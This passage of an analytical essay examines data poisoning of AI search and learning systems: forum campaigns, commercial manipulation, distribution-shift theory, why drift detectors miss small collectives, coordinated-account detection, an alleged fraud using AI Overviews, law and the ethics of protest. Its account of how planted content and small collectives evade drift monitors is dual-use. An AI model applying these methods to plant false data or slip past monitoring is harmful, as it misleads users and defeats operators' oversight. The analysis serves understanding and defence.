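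A company can use the same method as r/PoisonAI, which is to put text on a page that AI search is likely to retrieve, and wait. The forum's members announce what they are doing, choose claims that no sensible person would believe, and celebrate when a newspaper writes about them, but a company selling something needs a plausible recommendation that nobody notices. The known cases are therefore probably unrepresentative, since successful commercial ones would be the hardest to find.

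The peptide sellers also may not count as an organised group. One firm that writes all the comments under different names is not a collective, and competing firms that spam the same forum have no agreed plan.

Companies also worry about sabotage by competitors. Charlie Marchant, who runs a search marketing agency, told Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* that a competitor could pay for or coordinate posts, reviews and comparison pages that make a rival look worse. Digiday names no company that has been harmed this way. Recommended defences include publishing more product guides and correcting false claims in Reddit discussions, in the hope that AI search will pick up the corrections too.

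After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, several online communities reported finding content intended to manipulate AI answers, and they changed how they moderate. Their moderators now have to judge whether an enthusiastic comment about a supplement comes from a customer, a salesman or a prankster. Comments from all three can affect an AI's answer in the same way.

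## How organised manipulation differs from ordinary distribution shift

A moderator judging an enthusiastic comment about a supplement has to decide whether it is part of an organised campaign. Anyone who runs a learning system faces the same difficulty, because organised manipulation is only one of many reasons data changes. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, or between one training set and the next.

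### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an item's features, x, and its label, y, is P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the features. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of this changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. When wages rise across a country, a lender gets more applications from people with high incomes, even if someone with a given income is as likely to repay as before.
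- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. During a pandemic more patients have the disease, although it causes the same symptoms, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of it.
- In concept drift, P(y|x) changes but P(x) stays the same. After 2020, radiologists might label a certain patchy shadow on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, where earlier they would have labelled it bacterial pneumonia.

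The medical examples come from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) and the wage example from *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Real changes rarely fit only one category. If wages rise because of inflation, an income of $40,000 no longer indicates the same risk of default, so the lender faces concept drift as well. The terms also vary between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint probability.

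These categories describe the change but not its cause. The freelancers who add an unusual dash and the label "web developer" to their profiles change P(x), because more profiles contain the dash. They also change P(y|x), because most profiles with the dash now have that label. The spammers who sent Gmail false reports changed only labels, which is concept drift. But a million honest readers who tired of a newsletter and reported it as spam would also cause concept drift.

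### Four causes

Many shifts come from outside events, such as a pandemic or a broken sensor, which would have happened without the model.

Some distribution shifts are reactions to the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning theory usually assumes that data comes from a fixed distribution, D. In their framework, it comes from D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use.

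Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example involves two kinds of people and an outcome that a model predicts for each. Suppose that without a model the outcome happens to 70% of one kind and 30% of the other. Suppose also that a prediction above 50% raises the real share and a prediction below 50% lowers it, in both cases by a tenth of the prediction's distance from 50%. A model trained on the original data predicts 70% and 30%. Once in use, it moves the real shares to 72% and 28%. The operator retrains the model on the new data, which moves the shares to 72.2% and 27.8%, and further retraining barely changes them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

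A model that predicted 75% and 25% would have a slightly lower average squared error, because it would make people's outcomes more predictable. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. Repeated retraining may also never produce a stable model. If drivers avoid every road that a traffic service calls busy, the service may call the same road busy one week and clear the next.

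*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. The effect can be large. In an online experiment that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, consistently ranking the top search result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66%.

People may also change their own data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn this can raise the number by filling the attic with unread books.

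The paper treats this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then changes its data if the change costs less than the better result is worth. Suppose the school requires 100 books, a second-hand book costs $5 and admission is worth $400 to a family. Every family with 21 to 99 books will then buy enough to reach 100, so the school will see many families with exactly 100 and none in that range. The school could raise the requirement to 180, which would be worth meeting only for families that already own more than 100, but many of those families would then have to buy more books.

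The families clustered at 100 did not need to coordinate, although the cluster looks like the result of an agreement, because a family's books help its own child whatever other families do. A freelancer who adds the dash alone probably gains nothing, because one profile is unlikely to change what the classifier learns. A collective's plan works only if enough people follow it. This dependence on others distinguishes the fourth cause, an agreed plan, from the strategic behaviour of individuals.

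The causes can also combine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a collective's members gain, on average, the value of a favourable prediction multiplied by the plan's success rate, provided the mark itself costs them nothing. If the web-development tag brings in $100 a month and the plan works on 95% of profiles, the expected gain is $95 a month. The gain falls to zero if clients ignore the tag, however well the classifier has learned to link the dash to it.

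### Listeners who train their own recommendations

An experiment with a music player shows how much people's behaviour can change in the same direction without any organisation. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

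The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information. The music player chose songs at random in both sessions, so only the instructions differed.

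Participants who had heard that ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard that listening time mattered. The ratio in the paper's abstract is 1.9, but these averages give 1.8. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

Hints in the instructions explain at most part of the result. Participants who had heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than those who had heard nothing, although neither group's instructions mentioned ratings. People who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, and nobody had told them that these counted. Participants who had heard that listening time mattered varied it somewhat more from song to song, but the difference could be due to chance.

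In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do such things on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones, and some keep separate accounts for different moods. Cen and colleagues did not observe this behaviour directly, and the experiment does not show whether it improves anyone's recommendations.

Receiving the same information about the algorithm was enough to make these people change their data in the same way within minutes, even though they had no common goal. A popular article on how a video app counts likes could have the same effect on a million users overnight.

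### What a drift alarm can miss

Operators can test new data for shifts automatically. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods on images. Because an image has many features, a program first condenses each one, for example to 32 numbers. A statistical test then compares each number's values in samples of old and new data, and flags a shift if any difference is too large to be due to chance. Another method trains a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If the classifier does better than random guessing, the data has changed.

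A small collective hardly affects such tests. In the mixture model that Hardt and colleagues used for collective action, the firm's data is P = αP* + (1 − α)P0. Subtracting the base distribution, P0, from both sides gives:

P − P0 = α(P* − P0)

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It can't exceed 1, so the distance between P and P0 is at most α. For the 200 freelancers among 100,000, α is 0.002, so the frequency of any feature or combination of features changes by at most 0.2 percentage points.

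With 10,000 old profiles, 10,000 new ones and 32 numbers for each, a standard test that Rabanser and colleagues used detects a shift only when the difference reaches about 2.7 percentage points, about 13 times the largest difference that the 200 freelancers could cause. The other method does no better, because even a perfect classifier could tell old profiles from new ones only 50.1% of the time. The smallest share of altered items in the experiments was 10%, and Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

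Only about ten people outside the collective use the dash (ξ is 0.0001). The collective therefore supplies 200 of the 210 examples, or about 95%, from which the classifier learns what the dash predicts, even though it shifts the whole dataset by at most 0.2%.

An operator who happened to count dashes would notice this, since a sample of 10,000 profiles would contain about 21 instead of one. A program that counted every word and symbol could also find it, but it would report each month's new product names, slang and film titles too, and somebody would have to decide which mattered. A signal can also be a combination of ordinary things, such as a song in a certain place in a playlist, and there are far too many combinations to count.

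Other alarms monitor the model's mistakes. The Drift Detection Method, an early and popular one, signals a change in the data when the error rate rises. If the classifier is wrong about 3% of profiles, 200 relabelled profiles could raise the error rate to 3.2% at most. If only real web developers add the dash, the error rate need not rise at all, because their labels are correct.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, conclude that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from drift that an attacker has faked. A likely reason, given in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), is that most detectors treat drift as independent of the classifier, whereas an attacker chooses changes based on how the classifier behaves.

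Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector meant to ignore planted examples, and report that it performed well in tests on standard data streams. Such a detector has to treat some unusual data as false. If 200 people take up a new profession, their profiles will be few, unusual and similar to each other, like planted examples, and a system that uses the detector may be slow to learn from them.

### When the data is identical

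No test of the pooled data can prove that people coordinated. Suppose 200 freelancers who had never heard of the site's classifier took the same web-development course, and the course's profile template contained the unusual dash. If each of them filled in the template and listed web development as a skill, the site would have exactly the data that the collective would have produced, and its classifier would learn the same thing from it.

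The mathematics makes the same point. Korycki and Krawczyk describe ordinary incremental drift, in which data moves steadily from an old distribution, D0, to a new one, D1, with this formula:

(1 − αj)D0 + αjD1

Here αj rises from 0 to 1 over time. If it stops at 0.002, the formula is the mixture model of a collective with 0.2% of the data. Neither the formula nor a dataset without names, dates or messages shows why people changed.

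An operator who only wants to protect the classifier may not need to know the cause of the shift. It can delete the dash from every profile, which treats the collective and the graduates alike. The cause matters if the operator wants to suspend accounts or publicly accuse people.

### Evidence from outside the pooled data

An operator can narrow down the cause using records of who changed what, and when. If the 200 freelancers had acted independently, knowing that one of them had added the dash would not help the operator predict whether the others had. A strong link between accounts therefore rules out independent choices, but it does not establish an agreement, because the graduates are linked too, through their template.

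A sudden burst of changes does not by itself show organised manipulation. Two hundred changes in one evening are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a television programme or a software update could have caused them. The order of events is more informative. If an appeal for such changes appears at noon and they begin at 12:05, the appeal probably caused them, especially if they include some arbitrary detail that it asked for.

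Changes that make sense only in relation to the model are better evidence of intent. In the playlist simulation, the most effective plan for a small collective was to insert a new song right after the rarest song in each playlist. The average playlist had 66 songs, so a song inserted at random would land right after the rarest one about once in 67 times, or in about four of 250 playlists. If it appeared there in all 250, taste would be a very poor explanation, since listeners seldom know which of their songs is the rarest on the platform. Each playlist would still look normal, because the experiment's authenticity constraint allowed only one added song.

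This evidence rules out most outside events but leaves other causes possible. The parents with unread books were also responding to a model, and an app that automatically rearranges playlists could put the song in the same place in thousands of them.

Public instructions are usually the clearest evidence of an agreed plan. The #DeclineNow couriers published their $7 minimum, and the purpose of r/PoisonAI is clear from its name. An investigator also has to match the instructions to changes in the data, because people may not have followed them. The instructions should also include a shared aim. Cen and colleagues mention tutorials that teach people to "train" their social media feeds, but the readers of a tutorial follow the same instructions without forming a group.

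An investigator can also wait for the campaign to end or the model to change. Each cause leads to a different prediction:

| Cause | If the group calls off its campaign | If the operator changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | No effect | No effect on the event |
| Reaction to predictions | No effect | The data moves again as people react to new predictions |
| Individuals seeking better results | No effect | People adapt once they learn what the new model rewards |
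| Agreed plan | New altered data falls off quickly | The old plan continues until organisers issue another |

These predictions are easiest to test when the group is small and disciplined. The data a campaign submitted stays in the training set after the campaign stops, so the model may keep behaving as the group wanted. The investigator therefore has to look at newly submitted data rather than the model's answers.

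### Looking for accounts that act together

An operator can search for linked accounts by comparing them in pairs and building a network in which a line joins any two accounts that have enough in common. Popular items should count for little, because many unrelated listeners add the same worldwide hit. If two accounts share three songs that each appear in just 20 of a million playlists, the overlap is harder to explain as coincidence. The operator should then look more closely at groups of accounts with many lines between them.

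A stricter method requires accounts to act together repeatedly. Suppose 50 of a million accounts add an obscure song within the same hour, and 50 add a different obscure song within an hour the next week. If both groups were random, they would share 0.0025 accounts on average. An overlap of 40 accounts could not be due to chance.

Both methods show that the accounts are linked, but they can't distinguish an agreement from a shared interest, which is a more plausible alternative than chance. The regular listeners of a radio show, for example, might add its closing song to their playlists every Friday, so the same accounts would turn up each week without any agreement.

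The platform itself may also cause accounts to act alike. A recommender that suggests the same obscure song to 5,000 similar listeners on a Friday morning will make many of their accounts behave similarly by the afternoon. The operator can check its records and exclude changes that followed a recommendation. An outside researcher who sees only public playlists cannot, and may mistake the recommender's influence for a campaign.

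#### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector will wrongly flag many people if collectives are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On the freelancers' site, it would flag 198 of the 200 members and 998 other people, so about five out of six flagged users would not be members. For half of the flagged users to be members, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of the other users.

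The errors would also be more common for some groups than others. Fans of one singer play the same songs on the day of a release. Activists follow each other, read the same posts and sign the same petitions. A detector that looks for similar behaviour will flag such people far more often than a random user. Its error rate among random users is therefore a poor guide to how often it will wrongly flag these groups, and the operator should test it on genuine fan clubs and political groups before using it.

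People who react to news are just as easy to misjudge. Suppose a video shows a restaurant chain mistreating its staff, and 3,000 people give the chain one-star ratings that evening. Most have seen the video, some have copied their friends, and 150 belong to a trade union that asked its members to post ratings. Only the union members followed an agreed plan, and some of them would have posted anyway. A detector that looks for similar timing may flag all 3,000 people. A detector that looks for connections between accounts may flag the union members, but also a group of old school friends.

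It would help if companies reported separately whether accounts are fake, whether they acted alike and whether the people behind them followed a plan, because each finding needs different evidence. An account with ten years of varied activity is probably not fake, but its owner may well have joined a campaign. A company that calls all three "coordinated" makes it hard for users to contest a mistake.

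### Jokes and errors that copy themselves

The same problem arises with text on the web. If twenty websites repeat the same false claim, someone may have organised them, or they may have copied each other.

In Search Engine Journal, Lily Ray proposed that a false report of a Google ranking update spread because automated sites copied one AI-generated page. This explanation involves no plan. She calls it a working theory and has not traced every copy.

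Ray did test part of it in January 2026, when she published an AI-written article on her blog about another invented update. Google had supposedly approved this one "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reported the update as real. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it did not match Google's usual announcements. Ray deleted the article after hearing that automated feeds and other sites were spreading it.

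Someone therefore made the false claim deliberately, but others copied it unwittingly. From the copies alone, no one could have told this case from the earlier one, in which the error was probably an accident. The date of each page would help, because the earliest page may show where the claim began and whether it was deliberately false.

Articles may be similar without anyone having copied. During a real Google update in March 2026, Ray found several AI-written articles that announced the "winners and losers" before the update had finished and named no websites. The owners of similar programs could have given them the same topic and got similar filler.

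A joke can mislead a system even if nobody copies it. Suppose someone joked on a cooking forum in 2013 that a spoonful of sand makes soup creamier, and an AI search tool now gives this as a tip. The writer could not have been targeting the tool, which did not exist then, and the single post was not part of any plan.

The table sorts these cases and the earlier ones:

| Case | What links the changes? | Is a model the target? | Did a group agree on a plan? | Most useful evidence |
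|---|---|---|---|---|
| News event: a singer dies and people play her songs | The news | No | No | When the news broke |
| Viral trend: a song from a film spreads | Friends, the film and the platform's recommendations | No | No | Records of shares and recommendations |
| Old joke that AI search repeats as advice | Nothing: there is only one post | No | No | The date of the post |
| AI-written errors that copy each other | Automatic copying | Usually not | No | The earliest copy |
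| Fan campaign: members add a song to their playlists | Shared instructions | Yes, if they want to change recommendations | Yes | The instructions, and edits that match them |
| Seller with 200 fake accounts | One person controls them all | Yes | No, since there is no group | Who controls the accounts |

A case can move from one row of the table to another. Suppose 250 fans get a new song recommended for about 6,000 of a million playlists (0.6%, roughly the best result in the simulation). If the owners of one in ten of those playlists add the song because they like it, 600 people outside the campaign will soon outnumber the fans. The organisers can then end the campaign, and the song may keep spreading as an ordinary trend.

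## Who is harmed, what the law says and whether it can be justified

Evidence that a group followed an agreed plan doesn't show whether the plan hurt anyone, broke a law or was wrong. Fans who promote an unknown song and pranksters who plant false medical advice may be equally well organised, but few people would judge them the same way.

### The possible losers

So far, campaigns have mainly embarrassed the companies they target and taken up their time. DuckDuckGo had to correct its answer about President Trump's death and explain it to the press, and Stack Overflow's moderators had to restore defaced posts. It is unknown whether any protest has made a commercial model worse, so heavier losses are only a prediction.

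Data poisoning can harm other users even if no model changes. A programmer who opened a defaced Stack Overflow answer before moderators restored it found a protest message instead of a solution, and some Reddit threads with overwritten comments may never be readable again. The evidence of harm through a model comes from experiments. The playlist strategy hardly affected other listeners, but the simulated data strikes worsened recommendations even for users who hadn't joined.

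Small developers could suffer more than the large companies that protesters have in mind. Suppose a campaign puts 5,000 false documents on the web and every developer collects all of them. The false documents would make up 0.00005% of a large company's ten billion documents but 0.05% of a university group's ten million. The university group probably also has weaker filters. This is a prediction, since no known campaign has demonstrably damaged a small developer's model.

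TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* predicts similar trouble for hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often use narrower data and have fewer security checks, but it cites no cases. Narrow data can also protect a system, because a hospital model trained only on the hospital's own records will not take in Reddit posts. The danger is greater if the hospital builds on a general language model or lets its software search the web.

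The remaining losers are people who act on a wrong answer. The best evidence that this happens comes from an alleged fraud.

### The man who said he was a 49er

On 24 August 2026, the FBI and other officers arrested Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice, 18, at the airport in Boise, Idaho. According to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026), Love often posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and met most of the women he deceived through dating apps, while the accomplice played his financial adviser. Prosecutors say the two took about $1.3 million from 26 women for investments that did not exist.

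Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. According to a court document quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026), search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he played for the team, because of his false posts on social media. Love also used the mistake himself in a video described in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI case widens against man who posed as an NFL player* (2026). He displayed a Google AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the 49ers and told viewers, "That's not me, that's Google."

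The two men allegedly wanted money, and nothing suggests that they were protesting against AI companies or belonged to a larger group. The poisoning may also have been unintentional. Love's posts were meant to impress women, and he may have noticed the wrong answers only later and then exploited them, although the Los Angeles Times says he manipulated AI.

It is also unclear how much harm the AI answers did. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google introduced AI Overviews. In their press release, prosecutors describe fake banking apps and staged video calls but do not mention AI. By late September, another 35 women had told the FBI they were victims, and investigators were still checking their reports. The number of women who relied on an AI answer is not public.

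These are still allegations, and the law presumes both men innocent. Love has been indicted for wire fraud conspiracy, according to CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*. If the court document is right, an AI answer could mislead the women who sensibly checked his story.

### What the EU requires of developers

The clearest legal duties fall on developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names data poisoning and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

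The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as sorting job applications. It does not include music recommenders, and a chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions. Article 15 also places no duty on users, so a fan or forum member can't breach it.

Even where the article applies, it leaves much unclear. Suppose the freelancers' job site counted as high-risk once these rules apply. The members who add an unusual dash have accounts and are filling in their own profiles, so it is debatable whether they are unauthorised third parties. The words "where appropriate" also give the site some discretion over how much checking is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

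Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release is influenced by its own biased outputs. The developer must reduce that risk as far as possible. A site may therefore have to handle users' ordinary reactions to its model under one paragraph and poisoning under the next, although both can produce the same data.

A duty to prevent poisoning could also help companies justify suppressing protest. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) warn that defences against attacks on machine learning can suppress dissent and limit outside investigation of these systems. Their case study is facial recognition, but a job site that suspended organised freelancers on security grounds would raise the same concern.

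### What users risk

The legal position of individual users is less clear. Three academics at Monash University in Australia write only that criminal penalties "may apply" under US or UK law on computer fraud and misuse. Their April 2026 article for The Conversation also appeared in Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026).

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it information. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data.

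Much depends on authorisation in both countries. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's server plainly has none. A fan who adds a song to her playlist is using a feature the company offers. An illustrator who posts an altered picture of a fox on his own website sends nothing to the developer, whose crawler collects it. The fan and the illustrator would probably be much harder to convict than the hacker. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a thousand people who deliberately feed false reports into a company's system. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) noted that the law was uncertain for some attacks on machine learning.

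A false claim about a real person or business could also lead to a defamation suit, whether or not a model repeats it.

#### Platform terms and Google's spam rules

Platforms can act without going to court. The Monash academics think that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. But terms bind only people who have accepted them, so they don't cover an illustrator who has no account with the company. In practice, the terms of the site where people post matter more, as Stack Overflow's suspensions showed.

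Google's spam policies for websites count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google published the clarification about AI responses on 15 May 2026 and presented it as applying existing rules.

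The penalty works against a company that promotes itself on its own website, but it hardly affects a member of r/PoisonAI, who would lose nothing if Google demoted a page on Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that Google began enforcing the rule with a spam update in June. To help explain why enforcement is difficult, it cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that one planted comment can change an AI recommendation. Google's policies also don't apply to DuckDuckGo, where the rabies story appeared.

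Website owners who set traps for AI crawlers could lose ordinary visitors who find them through Google. These traps can use hidden links and masses of pages that make little sense to a reader, and Google treats both as spam when their purpose is to manipulate search rankings. Traps have a different purpose, but Google finds violations partly with automated systems, which may not be able to tell the difference.

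#### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Platforms imposed all the known penalties in the user campaigns described so far. It is unclear whether anyone has prosecuted or sued a participant, because most accounts come from journalists, who can miss a lawsuit or a private settlement. The Love case is not a precedent, because prosecutors accuse him of taking people's money by fraud, which would be a crime even without any effect on search engines.

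### The case for poisoning as protest

The Monash academics argue that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They start from the idea that breaking the law can be justifiable when lawful practices cause serious injustice. They say AI companies operate with state approval in ways that affect people's privacy, copyright, work and safety. In their view, poisoning intended to prevent harms such as mass unemployment or damage to elections could fit the principles of justice on which democratic institutions rest.

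The argument is weakest in its step from the injustice to the remedy. Someone can accept all its claims about AI companies and still ask how false posts would prevent unemployment, and no known campaign has shown that they would.

The historical comparisons have a similar problem. The academics mention the Montgomery bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The boycotters withheld their custom, which resembles a data strike. Salting the sugar is closer to data poisoning, and it spoiled the guests' coffee.

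In their work on data leverage, Vincent and colleagues give a good reason to let people bargain over their data. But helping a competitor, which they also describe as a lever, puts pressure on a company without misleading anyone.

Albert and colleagues show that some attacks on machine learning can serve socially desirable ends. They name perturbing inputs, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and membership inference (finding out whether a model's training data included a particular record). A woman who uses membership inference to learn whether a company trained on her photograph does not make the model worse for other people. The research therefore supports some resistance to machine learning, but justifying poisoning would take a further argument.

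### Four conditions

The Monash academics quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who regarded civil disobedience as illegal by definition. An artist who alters her own pictures probably breaks no law, so she doesn't need this defence. For people who do break a law or a platform's rules, philosophers in Rawls's tradition usually ask whether the act was public, a last resort and proportionate, and whether the participants accepted the consequences. Three of these conditions are fairly easy to compare across campaigns:

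| Campaign | Public? | Last resort? | Consequences accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow edits | Yes: users posted open protest messages | Partly: the site did not let them delete their posts, but they could stop contributing | Partly: users acted through their own accounts, and at least one complained about his suspension |
| r/PoisonAI | Partly: the forum's name is honest, its posts are not | No sign of it | Doubtful: the moderator is anonymous |
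| Poison Fountain | Partly: the aim is public, the members are not | Its anonymous source claims that regulation can no longer work | Doubtful: the members are anonymous |

Publicity tends to make poisoning less effective. Moderators can easily find and reverse an open protest message, while a false claim is most likely to survive if it looks sincere. Defenders of poisoning could answer that a group may announce its plan without marking every item, as Poison Fountain does. Such an announcement informs the companies, but it doesn't tell an ordinary reader which items are false.

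Opponents can argue that poisoning is not a last resort, because there are other ways to resist AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, mentions copyright lawsuits and campaigns for stricter regulation. Defenders reply that a lawsuit can cost more than an illustrator earns and take years, by which time the company has trained its model. This is a fair defence of someone who has asked a platform to remove her work and got nowhere, but it does little to justify people who plant absurd news because they hate generative AI.

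Proportion is the hardest condition to meet. The better a campaign works, the more harm it does, because it succeeds by giving wrong answers to people who trust them. The Monash academics concede that because users trust AI too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. Defenders may point out, correctly, that the companies chose to release unreliable products and to collect data carelessly. DuckDuckGo, for example, deserves some blame for treating a story about a vice president's bite as news. But a company's carelessness does not excuse someone who set out to make its answers false.

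In the Polish blog post *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) is also sceptical. A trick once led Google's AI Overviews to describe a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski agrees that such tricks easily expose the limits of AI but finds it hard to see them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text.

Expecting protesters to accept the consequences can be unfair when nobody knows what they are. A protester might accept a week's suspension but not an uncertain risk of prosecution, and an employee of an AI company who takes part could lose her job. Anonymity is understandable in these cases, but it also means that nobody has to answer for a mistake, for example if someone takes a joke about a medicine seriously.

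### Shared sources and imitators

Opponents also worry about damage to sources that people read directly. The Monash academics list jokes on Reddit and edits to Wikipedia among the easy ways to poison data, but people will see a false sentence on Wikipedia before a model learns from it. TechRadar argues that adding more bad information worsens the problem that critics of AI complain about. Planted jokes make more work for moderators even if, as a defender could reply, they add few errors compared with the automated text already filling the web. Nobody has measured how much trust online communities have lost.

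The last objection is that fraudsters and governments can copy the methods. A government could plant a false account of a protest on the pages that AI search tends to retrieve. This is a prediction, but companies already do something similar to sell supplements. The FBI agent in charge of the Love case worried that others could replicate the fraud, though he meant the whole scheme rather than its use of AI.

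The defenders have the better argument on whether protesters teach criminals and marketers to poison data. Love allegedly began his scheme nearly four years before r/PoisonAI existed, marketers have their own reasons to study AI search, and criminals already know that people can post lies online. Ready-made tools do save imitators work, however, so their makers bear more responsibility than someone who posts a joke.

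### Protecting one's own work and planting false facts

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two activities as one. The Monash academics mention Glaze and Nightshade alongside websites full of invented information. They also mention CoProtector, which defends open-source code against exploitation, and Silverer, a tool from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police that lets people alter their own photographs to stop others using them in deepfakes.

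A person who uses Glaze or Silverer changes her own picture, and people can still see what it shows. A developer who does not use the picture suffers no harm. T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, describes data poisoning as a possible answer to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". He compares it with make-up patterns that artists devised to defeat facial recognition, which is a good comparison for this kind of protection.

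The argument that artists may poison their own drawings to protect them is weak when applied to someone who plants a false fact in a shared forum. The writer does not own the forum, and the claim misleads people who read it as well as corrupting the models trained on it. A developer can avoid the harm by respecting artists' rights, but someone who asks a model about a medicine has not taken any artist's work and has no such way to avoid it.

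Some cases lie between the two. An artist who uses Nightshade alters only her own pictures and tells viewers nothing false, but if enough artists succeed, a model may also draw dogs badly for customers who never copied anyone. The developer could have prevented this by asking the artists for permission. The Stack Overflow protesters edited answers they had written themselves, but they had given the site permission to use those answers, and other programmers relied on them. The protesters would have had a stronger case if they had left their old answers up and refused to write new ones.
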